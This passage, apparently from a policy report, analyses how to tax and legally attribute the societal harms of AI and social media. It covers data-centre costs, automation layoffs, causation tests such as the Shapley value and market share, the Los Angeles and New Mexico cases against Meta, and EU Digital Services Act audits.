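| Harm | What a tax office could count | What it would still not know |
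|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity and water costs near data centres | Kilowatt-hours and gallons, which utilities already record | How much of the use is for AI, and how scarce water is locally |
| Lost jobs | Spending on AI, or reports of automated tasks | Whether AI replaced workers or helped them |
| Misinformation | Only a stand-in, such as the amount of text generated | Which outputs misled people, and what they did as a result |

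Electricity is the closest parallel to carbon. The utility AEP Ohio told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Some of the increase was due to uncertainty, since a utility that builds for demand that never arrives may recover the cost from its other customers. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule follows Pigou's logic, although it isn't a tax, because it charges for the reservation that creates the risk. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

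Even when resource use is measured accurately, a price based on it can misstate the harm. Using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, so a single national rate would be too low in some places and too high in others. Electricity use is also a poor guide to slow social effects, because a chatbot that flatters its users doesn't necessarily use more power than one that challenges them.

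### Layoffs that cost other firms customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive a Pigouvian tax for a harm that companies do to one another. When a company replaces workers with AI, the workers have less to spend, and some of the lost spending would have gone to rival companies. The company keeps all the wage savings but bears only part of the lost sales.

In their model, w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits. Each automated job reduces spending on the industry by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. If N equal firms share the market, the firm that automates bears ℓ/N, and the tax that corrects its incentive is the rest:

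tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Suppose ten firms each pay workers $50,000 a year, and AI can do a worker's job for $15,000. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost wages, and workers spend half of their income in the industry. Automating a job saves the firm $35,000 but costs the industry $17,500 in sales. The firm itself loses only $1,750 of that, and the tax equals the $15,750 lost by the other nine. If each further job is harder to automate, the firms will automate about 1.9 times as many jobs as would maximise their combined profits. An agreement to automate less would be hard to sustain, because any firm would gain by breaking it and its rivals could not see how much it had automated.

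The tax depends heavily on what happens to the displaced workers. If they recover 90% of their wages, it falls to $2,250. If they move to jobs that pay 20% more, automation increases spending, and the correct policy is a subsidy of $4,500. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a tax to be the right policy, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting earnings losses. They accept that the effect may be too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly.

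The model may exaggerate the loss. In its basic version, automation leaves output unchanged, so lower spending lowers prices. The remaining customers save what firms lose in revenue, but the model counts people's money income rather than what it can buy. It also assumes at first that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Allowing them to do so shrinks the problem but usually doesn't eliminate it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at only one industry makes their estimate too low, since laid-off workers also cut their spending in other industries, but owners may also spend their extra profits there.

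Collecting the tax would also be difficult. Most of the change in the US payroll data came from reduced hiring, which a tax on layoffs would have missed. A tax on automated tasks would require officials to decide which tasks people would otherwise have done.

### When a price is the wrong tool

Some harms violate people's rights, and a tax would imply that a company may commit them if it pays. Faivre and Cen give privacy loss and discrimination as examples. If a lender could discriminate for a fee, it would do so whenever the profit exceeded the fee, and raising the fee would not make discrimination acceptable. This objection doesn't apply to every slow effect. Nobody has a right to varied short stories or an empty road, so a price is at least a reasonable way to think about those losses.

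The charge should also account for benefits to people other than the user. If one use does 13 cents of lasting damage to some of them and 5 cents of good to others, the charge should be 8 cents. Users' own benefits should not reduce the charge, because users already weigh them when they decide whether to use the system. The $172 billion that Americans may gain from chatbots is therefore an argument against banning them but not against charging for harm to others.

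A tax on a poor proxy for harm creates new problems. Suppose one chatbot conversation in twenty does 20 cents of harm and the others do none. The average harm is 1 cent, but a 1-cent tax on every conversation would discourage harmless conversations as much as harmful ones, and the tax on each harmful one would be a twentieth of the harm it does. If the tax were on the amount of text, companies could pay less by shortening replies without making them less harmful. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on the use of outside AI services could lead firms to build their own systems instead, and that companies may restructure to stay just below any threshold.

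Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax is worthwhile, because in their model the loss grows with the square of the error. The loss also grows this way outside their model if use falls in proportion to the tax, but a large enough error can make a tax worse than none. If the true harm were 13 cents, a 2-cent tax would remove about 28% of the loss from having no tax. If the true harm were 2 cents, a 13-cent tax could make the loss about 30 times larger than with no tax.

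A government that knew only that the harm was between 2 and 13 cents could set a tax of 4 cents. At worst, this would be no better than no tax, and if the true harm was 13 cents, it would remove about half of the loss. But this works only if the lowest plausible harm is above zero. Most chatbot studies measured effects on users, so they can't rule out that the net effect on everyone else is zero or even beneficial.

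Many American proposals avoid this problem because they aim to raise money, not to price a particular harm. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax, based on stock, on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Neither proposal requires an estimate of m or d. The money could pay for retraining or for the long studies needed to estimate m and d, but a one-time tax gives a company little reason to change its product, since it owes the same amount whether its chatbot flatters users or challenges them.

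## How can one company's share of the harm be worked out?

A tax can charge every company the same rate for the same activity, but a court that awards compensation has to decide which companies pay and how much. Lawyers usually start with the "but for" test, under which a company's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This counterfactual removes one company and leaves everything else in place. The test works when each company causes separate damage, but it can fail when their contributions combine.

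Suppose that teenagers in a town become ill from lack of sleep if they spend at least 100 minutes a night on social media, and that treating them costs $90 million. Platforms A, B and C each take up 60 minutes of a typical teenager's night. If A had never existed, teenagers would still have spent 120 minutes on B and C and become just as ill, so A does not count as a cause under the but-for test. The same is true of B and C, so no company counts as responsible, even though the teenagers would not have become ill if none of the three platforms had existed.

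If only A and B operated, each would be a cause, because removing either would prevent the illness. Once C also operates, removing A or B alone no longer prevents the illness, so neither counts as a cause by this test, even though nobody is healthier. An experiment that paid teenagers to leave one platform would miss the harm for the same reason. Substitution makes such failures more common, since a teenager who loses one app can spend that time on another.

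### Dividing the harm among several companies

The legal scholar Richard Wright set out a different test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Conduct counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without it. A and B together are enough, but B alone is not, so A is a cause. By the same reasoning, so are B and C. This fits most people's view of the example, but the test only determines whether each company is a cause, so a court would still have to divide the $90 million.

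The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula in 1953 for dividing what a group produces together. Imagine that the companies enter the town one at a time, and charge each with the harm that its arrival adds. The first arrival adds nothing, the second adds $90 million, and the third adds nothing. The Shapley value is a company's average charge over every possible order of arrival. Each company comes second in two of the six orders, so each owes a third, or $30 million. In general, company i's share is

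φ(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of companies, S is a group of companies that leaves out company i, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the harm that S would do without the others. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The shares always add up to the total harm.

Courts have more experience dividing harm by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimants' mothers had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage that caused cancer in some of the daughters years later. About 200 companies had made it, and the daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay a part of the award equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove it had not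 made the pills in question.

The reasoning was that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done. This assumes that every company's pills were equally dangerous. The DES cases also differ from social media cases because each claimant's mother might have taken only one company's pills, and the problem was to identify that company. A teenager's phone can show exactly which platforms the teenager used, but not how much each contributed to the harm.

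In the example, each platform has a third of the minutes, so market share gives the same answer as the Shapley value. Suppose instead that A and B each take up 98 minutes a night and C takes up 2. Any two platforms together still reach 100 minutes and no single one does, so C's share of the harm is still a third by the Shapley value, but about 1% by market share.

| Method | Three platforms with 60 minutes each | Platforms with 98, 98 and 2 minutes | Data required |
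|---|---|---|---|
| But for | No company is a cause | No company is a cause | The harm with all the companies, and with each one removed |
| Sufficient set | Every company is a cause | Every company is a cause | Which combinations of companies are enough to cause the harm |
| Shapley value | A third each | A third each | The harm under every combination of companies |
| Market share | A third each | 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% | Each company's share of use, and evidence that a minute on each does equal harm |

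If every minute of use did the same damage whatever the total, the Shapley value and market share would give the same shares, and the but-for test would work too. The methods give different answers in the example only because the harm appears suddenly at a threshold. In a real population, harm would probably rise more gradually, because some teenagers can tolerate more use than others. Charging C $30 million for two minutes a night would then be hard to defend.

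Market share is also the only method whose data a court could easily get. For ten companies, the Shapley value requires estimating the harm under 1,024 combinations of companies, most of which have never existed. But the market share method assumes that a minute on one platform does as much harm as a minute on another, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

### Contributions too small to notice

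In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the electric current through each of a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause agony, and Parfit concluded that all the torturers act wrongly. The same argument could be used against a company that says it hardly affects any one person.

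Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that ordinary reasoning about risk is enough to show why each button press is wrong. A victim who starts without pain and ends in agony must notice a change at some point. If one press in a hundred causes a noticeable change and nobody knows which, each press has a 1% chance of causing it, and that chance makes the press wrong. Critics reply that a victim might feel worse after a hundred presses without noticing a difference between any press and the one before.

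Kagan's argument applies to the news feed whose tiny average effect on trust in elections still moved hundreds of thousands of people past the midpoint. It does not help with the three platforms, because A's owners may know that B and C already take up 120 minutes. A then has no chance of making the difference, but it is still in the wrong under Parfit's principle.

A court could not apply that principle without a limit, because it covers even a driver who takes a shortcut through Leonia once a year. The principle also doesn't determine how much each member of the set should pay.

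### Harm in general and harm to one person

Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether a product can cause a kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it harmed a particular person). Strong evidence that a product can cause a harm can be weak evidence that it harmed a particular person.

Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 teenagers would develop depression without a platform, and 1,300 do with it. If the platform prevented no cases, it caused 300. But if nothing distinguishes the 1,300 from one another, each has only a 23% chance of being one of the 300. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so on these figures alone every claimant would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 300 cases it caused. If 2,100 had developed depression with the platform, the chance would be 52%. All of them could then win, including the 1,000 who would have been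 ill anyway.

A claimant can improve on these odds with personal evidence, such as medical records from before and after they started using the product, or a recovery after they stopped. Population studies rarely provide such evidence. For example, the study of Facebook's arrival at US colleges could not show which students Facebook had harmed.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, a single claimant, a 20-year-old woman, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the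 responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

California's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. After the verdict, Meta said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That is a good reason to doubt that Instagram alone made the plaintiff ill, but the jury did not have to find that it did.

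The 70% is Meta's share of the responsibility divided between the two companies that went to trial, not the share of her illness that Meta caused. The two companies' shares add up to 100%, so they leave nothing for TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial, or for anything else in her life. Juries don't publish their reasons, so nobody can tell whether the split reflects the hours she spent on each platform, how harmful each platform was, or how badly each company behaved. Half of the $6 million is punitive damages, which don't measure harm.

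The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

### New Mexico's public nuisance case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, did not have to prove specific causation for any child, because he sued Meta on behalf of the state. In the first of the case's two phases, a jury decided how many times Meta had broken a consumer protection law. The jury was told to count the under-18s who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. This but-for test concerned why young people used the platforms, so the jury did not have to estimate how many became ill.

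The second phase was about public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled on it in August 2026, in the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*. The ruling gives the example of a polluted stream. The pollution is not a public nuisance merely because it stops a hundred landowners from using the water, but it becomes one if it kills the fish that anyone may catch.

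Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may make a factory stop its emissions and repair existing harm, but may not close it or make it treat unrelated illnesses. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. The pollution reached the public through disrupted classes, crowded emergency rooms and overworked police. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026), who was an expert witness in the case, calls the ruling the first to find that a social media platform had caused a public nuisance.

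### How the judge linked the harm to Meta

The main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded. Ward estimated that 21% of 11–17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The figure was 26% for symptoms of depression, 20% for symptoms of anxiety, and 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

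Epidemiologists call such a figure an attributable fraction. A standard formula for it is

attributable fraction = p(R − 1)/(1 + p(R − 1))

where p is the share of people exposed and R is the exposed group's risk divided by the unexposed group's. If 80% of teenagers were exposed and exposure raised their risk by a third, the result would be 21%. But if half of that extra risk was really due to something the survey had not recorded, or to unhappy teenagers spending more time online, the true figure would be 12%.

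Ward's estimate is also large compared with the experimental evidence. He put the affected group at one in ten of all children aged 11 to 17, which implies that about 48% had at least one concern and that about 38% would have had one without social media. If mental health follows a bell curve, that change requires a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations. People who left Facebook in experiments improved by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. Both figures could be right, since those people left for only a few weeks while their friends stayed, and teenagers may be more vulnerable. But the experiments don't confirm an effect as large as Ward's.

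Ward's percentages describe social media as a whole, so Biedscheid needed other evidence to connect the harm to Meta. He relied on several kinds:

- The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that Meta's platforms specifically were a substantial contributing factor, and a state epidemiologist gave similar evidence.
- School staff said that Instagram caused more trouble than other platforms, including bullying and fights.
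- An internal Meta presentation from 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's teenage users showed signs of problematic use over one week.
- In a 2020 chat, a Meta employee attributed 80% of the prohibited connections between adults and minors to a feature that suggests people to contact.

The internal documents are the best evidence about Meta's products, especially for sexual exploitation, where a recommendation can lead directly to a contact. The teachers' evidence is weaker on causation, because teachers could see that quarrels involved Instagram but not whether the same pupils would have quarrelled on Snapchat instead.

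Meta disputed both the general link and its own part in it.

| Meta's argument | Biedscheid's answer |
|---|---|
| Studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health problems | Meta's experts took too narrow a view, and the evidence as a whole shows that it does |
| Many other conditions harm teenagers' mental health | A defendant must take vulnerable people as it finds them |
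| Teenagers use other companies' platforms more | Meta remains a cause even if other companies contributed |
| New Mexico has too few police to deal with online exploitation | Meta cannot pass the consequences of its platforms on to the police |

Under an old legal rule, someone who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury. The rule covers a child who was already struggling and got worse because of Instagram. It doesn't cover illness that poverty or abuse would have caused anyway, so it answers only part of Meta's argument.

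Biedscheid dealt with the other companies' contributions by following *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a Californian case about lead paint. The paint makers had argued that each should be liable only in proportion to its own contribution, and the court replied that "proportionality is not a causation issue". A company either contributed substantially to the nuisance or did not. Biedscheid also used New Mexico's standard jury instruction on causation, which similarly allows a cause to combine with others, as long as it is a significant link to the harm. The instruction puts the but-for requirement in brackets, and Biedscheid never found that there would have been no crisis without Meta. Under this approach, all three platforms in the example would be liable.

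### How the court reached $567 million

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to abate the nuisance. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that the money resembles payment for an environmental clean-up, whereas the jury's $375 million was a penalty for past conduct. Courts had ordered similar funds before, including in the lead paint case.

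The calculation began with the cost of remedying the harm. Dana Weiner, a child welfare expert, had drawn up a 15-year plan for the state, and an economist had estimated its cost. Biedscheid cut the period to five years because a longer plan would have treated harms that did not yet exist. He then made further reductions, including one for Meta's market share.

| Part of the fund | Amount | Reasons for the reduction |
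|---|---|---|
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million | Most of the work comes early |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million | Shorter period, market share |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million | Shorter period, market share |
| Treatment | $420 million | Shorter period, market share, no new hospitals or clinics |
| Implementation and evaluation | $9 million | Shorter period, market share |

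The ruling doesn't include the market share or Biedscheid's method for measuring it, and nobody can reliably calculate the share from the total. The state had asked for $3.7 billion, according to MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*. If that sum were spread evenly over 15 years, five years would cost about $1.23 billion, and $567 million is 46% of that. But the costs were probably uneven, and the 46% also reflects the exclusion of new buildings.

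A company's share depends heavily on how the market is defined. The ruling cites a 2024 survey in which 73% of US teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook. Adding these up gives Meta's platforms, Instagram and Facebook, 35% of daily use (70 out of 200). Without YouTube, which some people would class as television, Meta's share is 55%. Snapchat was the leading platform for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a child's intimate images, so counting those cases would give a different share again.

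Market share also served a different purpose here than in the DES case. The California Supreme Court used it to decide what each company owed when nobody could identify the maker of the pills. Biedscheid had already found Meta liable and used market share to reduce what the company owed, although Meta had not proposed a division of its own. He did not cite *Sindell* or require evidence that an hour on each platform does equal harm. He found that Instagram was worse than its rivals in some ways, which is a reason to charge Meta more than its share of use.

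The ruling also doesn't explain how the cost of the plan relates to Ward's percentages. If social media caused about a fifth of the cases, a fund for Meta's contribution should cover only Meta's part of that fifth. The state's plan was meant to address harms related to social media, but a clinic usually cannot tell which of its patients would have been well without social media.

### Appeals and settlements

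Meta said it would appeal. It can ask to delay payment until a higher court decides, but would owe interest if it lost, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Appeal courts mostly check whether the trial court applied the law correctly and had enough evidence for its findings. They could reject the public nuisance theory or the fund, but are unlikely to produce a better estimate of Meta's share.

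Other cases have ended without a ruling on causation. Later in August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, which ended another trial (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October it settled with a teenager during a trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The $17 billion isn't an estimate of harm, because a settlement reflects what each side expected to gain or lose by continuing the case, including legal costs and bad publicity. The $25 billion that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in a separate case isn't one either, because that case was about false statements on privacy (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

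### A lower standard than measurement

The jury in Los Angeles and Biedscheid both decided that Meta had contributed significantly to the harm, then chose a sum by judgement without calculating Meta's share. Researchers would not accept this as a solution to attribution, but courts were already using the approach before they applied it to technology companies. A court has to decide with the evidence it has, and if it waited for an exact share, the people harmed would go uncompensated in the meantime.

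When Meta's experts objected that the studies were not definitive, they were asking for more certainty than civil law requires. A claim that is 60% likely to be true can win in court, while a researcher would usually call the same evidence inconclusive. Because the legal standard is lower, a company will sometimes pay for harm it did not cause, and a verdict adds little to the scientific evidence. The New Mexico ruling is useful to researchers mainly because it put Meta's internal documents on the public record.

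### Harms with no identifiable victim

Public nuisance law is a promising basis for claims about societal harm because it protects a right that people hold in common, and nobody has to prove a personal injury. Institutions that bear the costs can also sue. US school districts have brought claims against social media companies, although the harm reaches them only through their pupils. The districts' lawyers argue in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) that the districts need not rule out every other possible cause, and that juries often deal with several causes acting together.

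A claim that a feed had weakened trust in elections would be much harder to win. New Mexico could show crowded hospitals and list treatment prices, but lost trust has no established treatment, so a judge would have no cost estimate to reduce. New Mexico's courts also grant orders only against harms that are already happening or highly probable, not ones that are "doubtful, eventual, or contingent", and the experiments on feeds have so far found small or uncertain political effects. Even a successful claim might pay for too little, because if the harm faded by 5% a year, 77% of it would remain when a five-year fund ended.

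Free speech is another obstacle. Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, autoplay or endless scrolling because these determine how users see other people's posts. Such orders might violate the First Amendment or Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users publish. He did ban most notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours, and limited their use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month. A lawsuit over political posts would raise the speech problem more directly than one over late-night notifications. Section 230 might protect a chatbot company less, since its system writes the replies itself.

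Biedscheid also worried that strict limits on Meta alone would send teenagers to its competitors. The three-platform example has the same problem. If A closed, every teenager would spend 120 minutes on B and C and be just as ill. To prevent the illness, an order would have to bind at least two of the companies. Only Meta was before the court, so Biedscheid left industry-wide limits on features such as endless scrolling to legislators and regulators.

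## Why do audits miss slow effects?

Courts usually deal with harm after it has happened. Regulators can look for harm earlier by requiring regular audits. An auditor needs criteria to judge a company against, evidence of what the company did, and a set period for that evidence to cover. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the company met the criteria.

This works well for routine tasks. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms to confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content, and an auditor can check a platform's records for those confirmations. The same method works badly for the news feed in the earlier example, which lowered its users' trust in elections by half a point a year.

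| Part of the audit | Confirming receipt of reports | Slowly lowering trust in elections |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The platform must send a confirmation without undue delay | Nobody has agreed how much lost trust is too much |
| Evidence | The platform's records of reports and replies | Surveys of the public, which the platform may never have run |
| Period | A year contains many reports | A year contains a small part of the effect |
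| Opinion | The records show whether the platform complied | The auditor needs to know how much people would trust elections without the feed |

A yearly audit can make a growing harm seem to fade. Suppose people recover only 5% of their lost trust each year. The feed lowers trust by 0.5 points in its first year but by only 0.19 points in its twentieth, because recovery offsets more of the new damage. An auditor who compared the start and end of the twentieth year would find less than half of the first year's harm, although the total loss had reached 6.4 points. Once the loss levelled off at 10 points, the same comparison would show no harm.

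To find the full loss, the auditor would need a measurement from before the launch and a way to separate the feed's effect from the effects of other changes since then. Facebook was about 20 years old when its first audit under the Act came out.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 requires these services to identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, operation and use, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. The Board brings together national regulators and the European Commission. Services must assess the risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

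Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, set out the four categories of risk in the Act:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health and personal well-being

Several of these harms could build up slowly, so the Act does cover the kind of effect that audits handle badly.

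Article 35 requires services to reduce the risks they find, using measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Under Article 37, each service must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check that it complies with the Act. The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the service must follow them or explain why it hasn't.

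These duties now extend to the chatbot ChatGPT. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added it to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, and Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large platforms.

### The first round

The first 19 services to come under these rules published their audits at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a service had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a measure against it.

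The firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) that these methods include inspecting documents, watching staff perform a task and interviewing managers, all at a particular moment. That is reasonable for a company's payment approvals, which will probably work the same way until somebody changes them. But a recommender system keeps responding to its users, so an accurate description of it in March may be a poor guide to what it shows people in September.

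Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* gives examples from EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube. For Facebook, EY mostly copied its criteria from the text of the Digital Services Act and added Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. For YouTube, EY inspected how the company had scored the probability and severity of each risk, but apparently didn't assess the risks itself. EY also checked that the main ranking factors in YouTube's documents and code matched those YouTube had published. This check could show that YouTube had described its algorithm accurately, but not how the algorithm affected people.

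EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. It explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel regards EY's statement as a surrender and argues that such doubts are a reason to test the algorithms.

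The auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress reached no conclusion on systemic risk and issued "disclaimers of opinion", because the Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions of the Act for Facebook alone. The disclaimer for TikTok covered risks from its feed, among others. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission later told the company to change the feed.

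X was the only service to receive negative opinions on its systemic risk duties. On the Act as a whole, every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reached its conclusions despite an open Commission investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to the risks. X also left some borderline posts up but showed them to fewer people. It treated this policy only as a safety measure and did not consider whether those posts might add to the risk.

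X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law, and hired another firm, BDO, for its next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating. Albert believes that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to be more cautious. X may have had other reasons, and some EU rules outside the Act require companies to change auditors periodically. But of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress switched.

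Even FTI's audit would probably have missed a slow effect. FTI criticised X for missing or incomplete analysis, but did not measure whether X had changed anyone's beliefs or trust.

### Later rounds

KPMG's analysis covers 23 audits published at the end of 2025. Across all duties, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits some of these services, so it has an interest in showing that the system works, but its figures for systemic risk are less encouraging.

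| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess the risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how algorithms, advertising and other factors affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Services did best on the duty to keep documents, which is also the easiest to check. On the other duties, auditors often asked for more formal documentation, especially of how new products might affect the risks. More than one service in six still received no conclusion from the auditors.

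The overall rise in positive opinions is weak evidence of progress, because four of the services were new to the audits and FTI's negative opinions on X dropped out of the figures when X changed auditor. The firms also disagreed about what an open investigation means for an audit. KPMG reports that BDO's opinions on X's individual duties were all positive or positive with comments, but that BDO gave a negative opinion overall because of the number of open investigations. At Facebook and Instagram, the auditor gave no overall opinion because of open investigations.

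Negative audit opinions on recommender systems fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% a year earlier, depending on the duty. These duties mostly require platforms to explain the main ranking factors and to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. A platform could comply with both while its feed slowly changed what millions of people believe.

One auditor did give a platform a negative opinion for endless scrolling, which might have slow effects, and for time-limited offers. Another part of the Act bans designs that deceive users or impair their ability to choose freely, so the auditor could judge the design against that ban without measuring what years of scrolling do to people.

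The companies' own risk assessments give auditors little useful evidence. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, examines how seven services, including Facebook, TikTok and X, assessed risks to elections and public debate in the second round of assessments. The groups found long lists of safety measures but no baseline figures, counterfactual analysis or measurable outcomes, so an auditor can confirm that a measure exists but not that it works.

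In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the third-round reports available by 1 December 2026, when some were still unpublished. Google had added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks, so at least one slow effect now appears on a company's list. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear how many it had missed.

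Repeating an assessment every year also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements, a risk that Meta identified but that stayed largely unchanged through its first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. Scams should be easier to track than lost trust, because many victims know they have lost money.

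### The auditors' defence

Auditors can reasonably say that nobody has told them what standard to apply. Solarova and colleagues note that the Act sets no specific threshold for evidence and leaves the Commission to judge each case. According to Liberties and EPD, the Board expressly declined to set benchmarks in its first report on systemic risks. An accounting firm that decided for itself how much polarization was acceptable would be making a political judgement it was not elected to make.

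The firms' argument for the disclaimers appears in a position paper from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. According to Albert, the paper advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have important evidence that they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal action if the Commission later contradicts them. EY holds that Meta is responsible for interpreting ambiguous terms in the law, and that EY's own job is to check compliance.

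Holznagel argues that nobody can check compliance with a rule without deciding what it means. If Meta defines the terms, EY is only checking whether Meta followed its own interpretation. Article 37 has no explicit exception for duties under investigation, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. The Commission's rules also require auditors to analyse whether measures against systemic risks are effective, not just confirm that they exist. Auditors might interpret the Act differently, but Holznagel thinks this would help regulators and companies work out a shared standard.

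The critics have the better argument about the skipped duties and untested algorithms, since FTI showed that an auditor could reach conclusions during an investigation. The lack of benchmarks is a more serious obstacle to auditing slow effects. A lawyer can interpret the word "effective", but that won't produce a figure for how much trust a country may lose because of a platform.

Benchmarks help when they exist. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with them. But these guidelines cover matters an auditor can inspect immediately, such as age checks and default settings. A benchmark for a slow effect would also have to specify how to measure the effect and over how many years.

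*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial solution for harm to fundamental rights. The Commission's rules already use a "materiality threshold", the point beyond which a company's errors would reasonably affect an auditor's conclusions. With the paper's decision tree, assessors would set an explicit threshold for each category of risk, and record how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible. This would at least draw attention to harms that fade slowly. But assessors would be relying on their own judgement, which could easily be wrong about an effect that nobody has measured.

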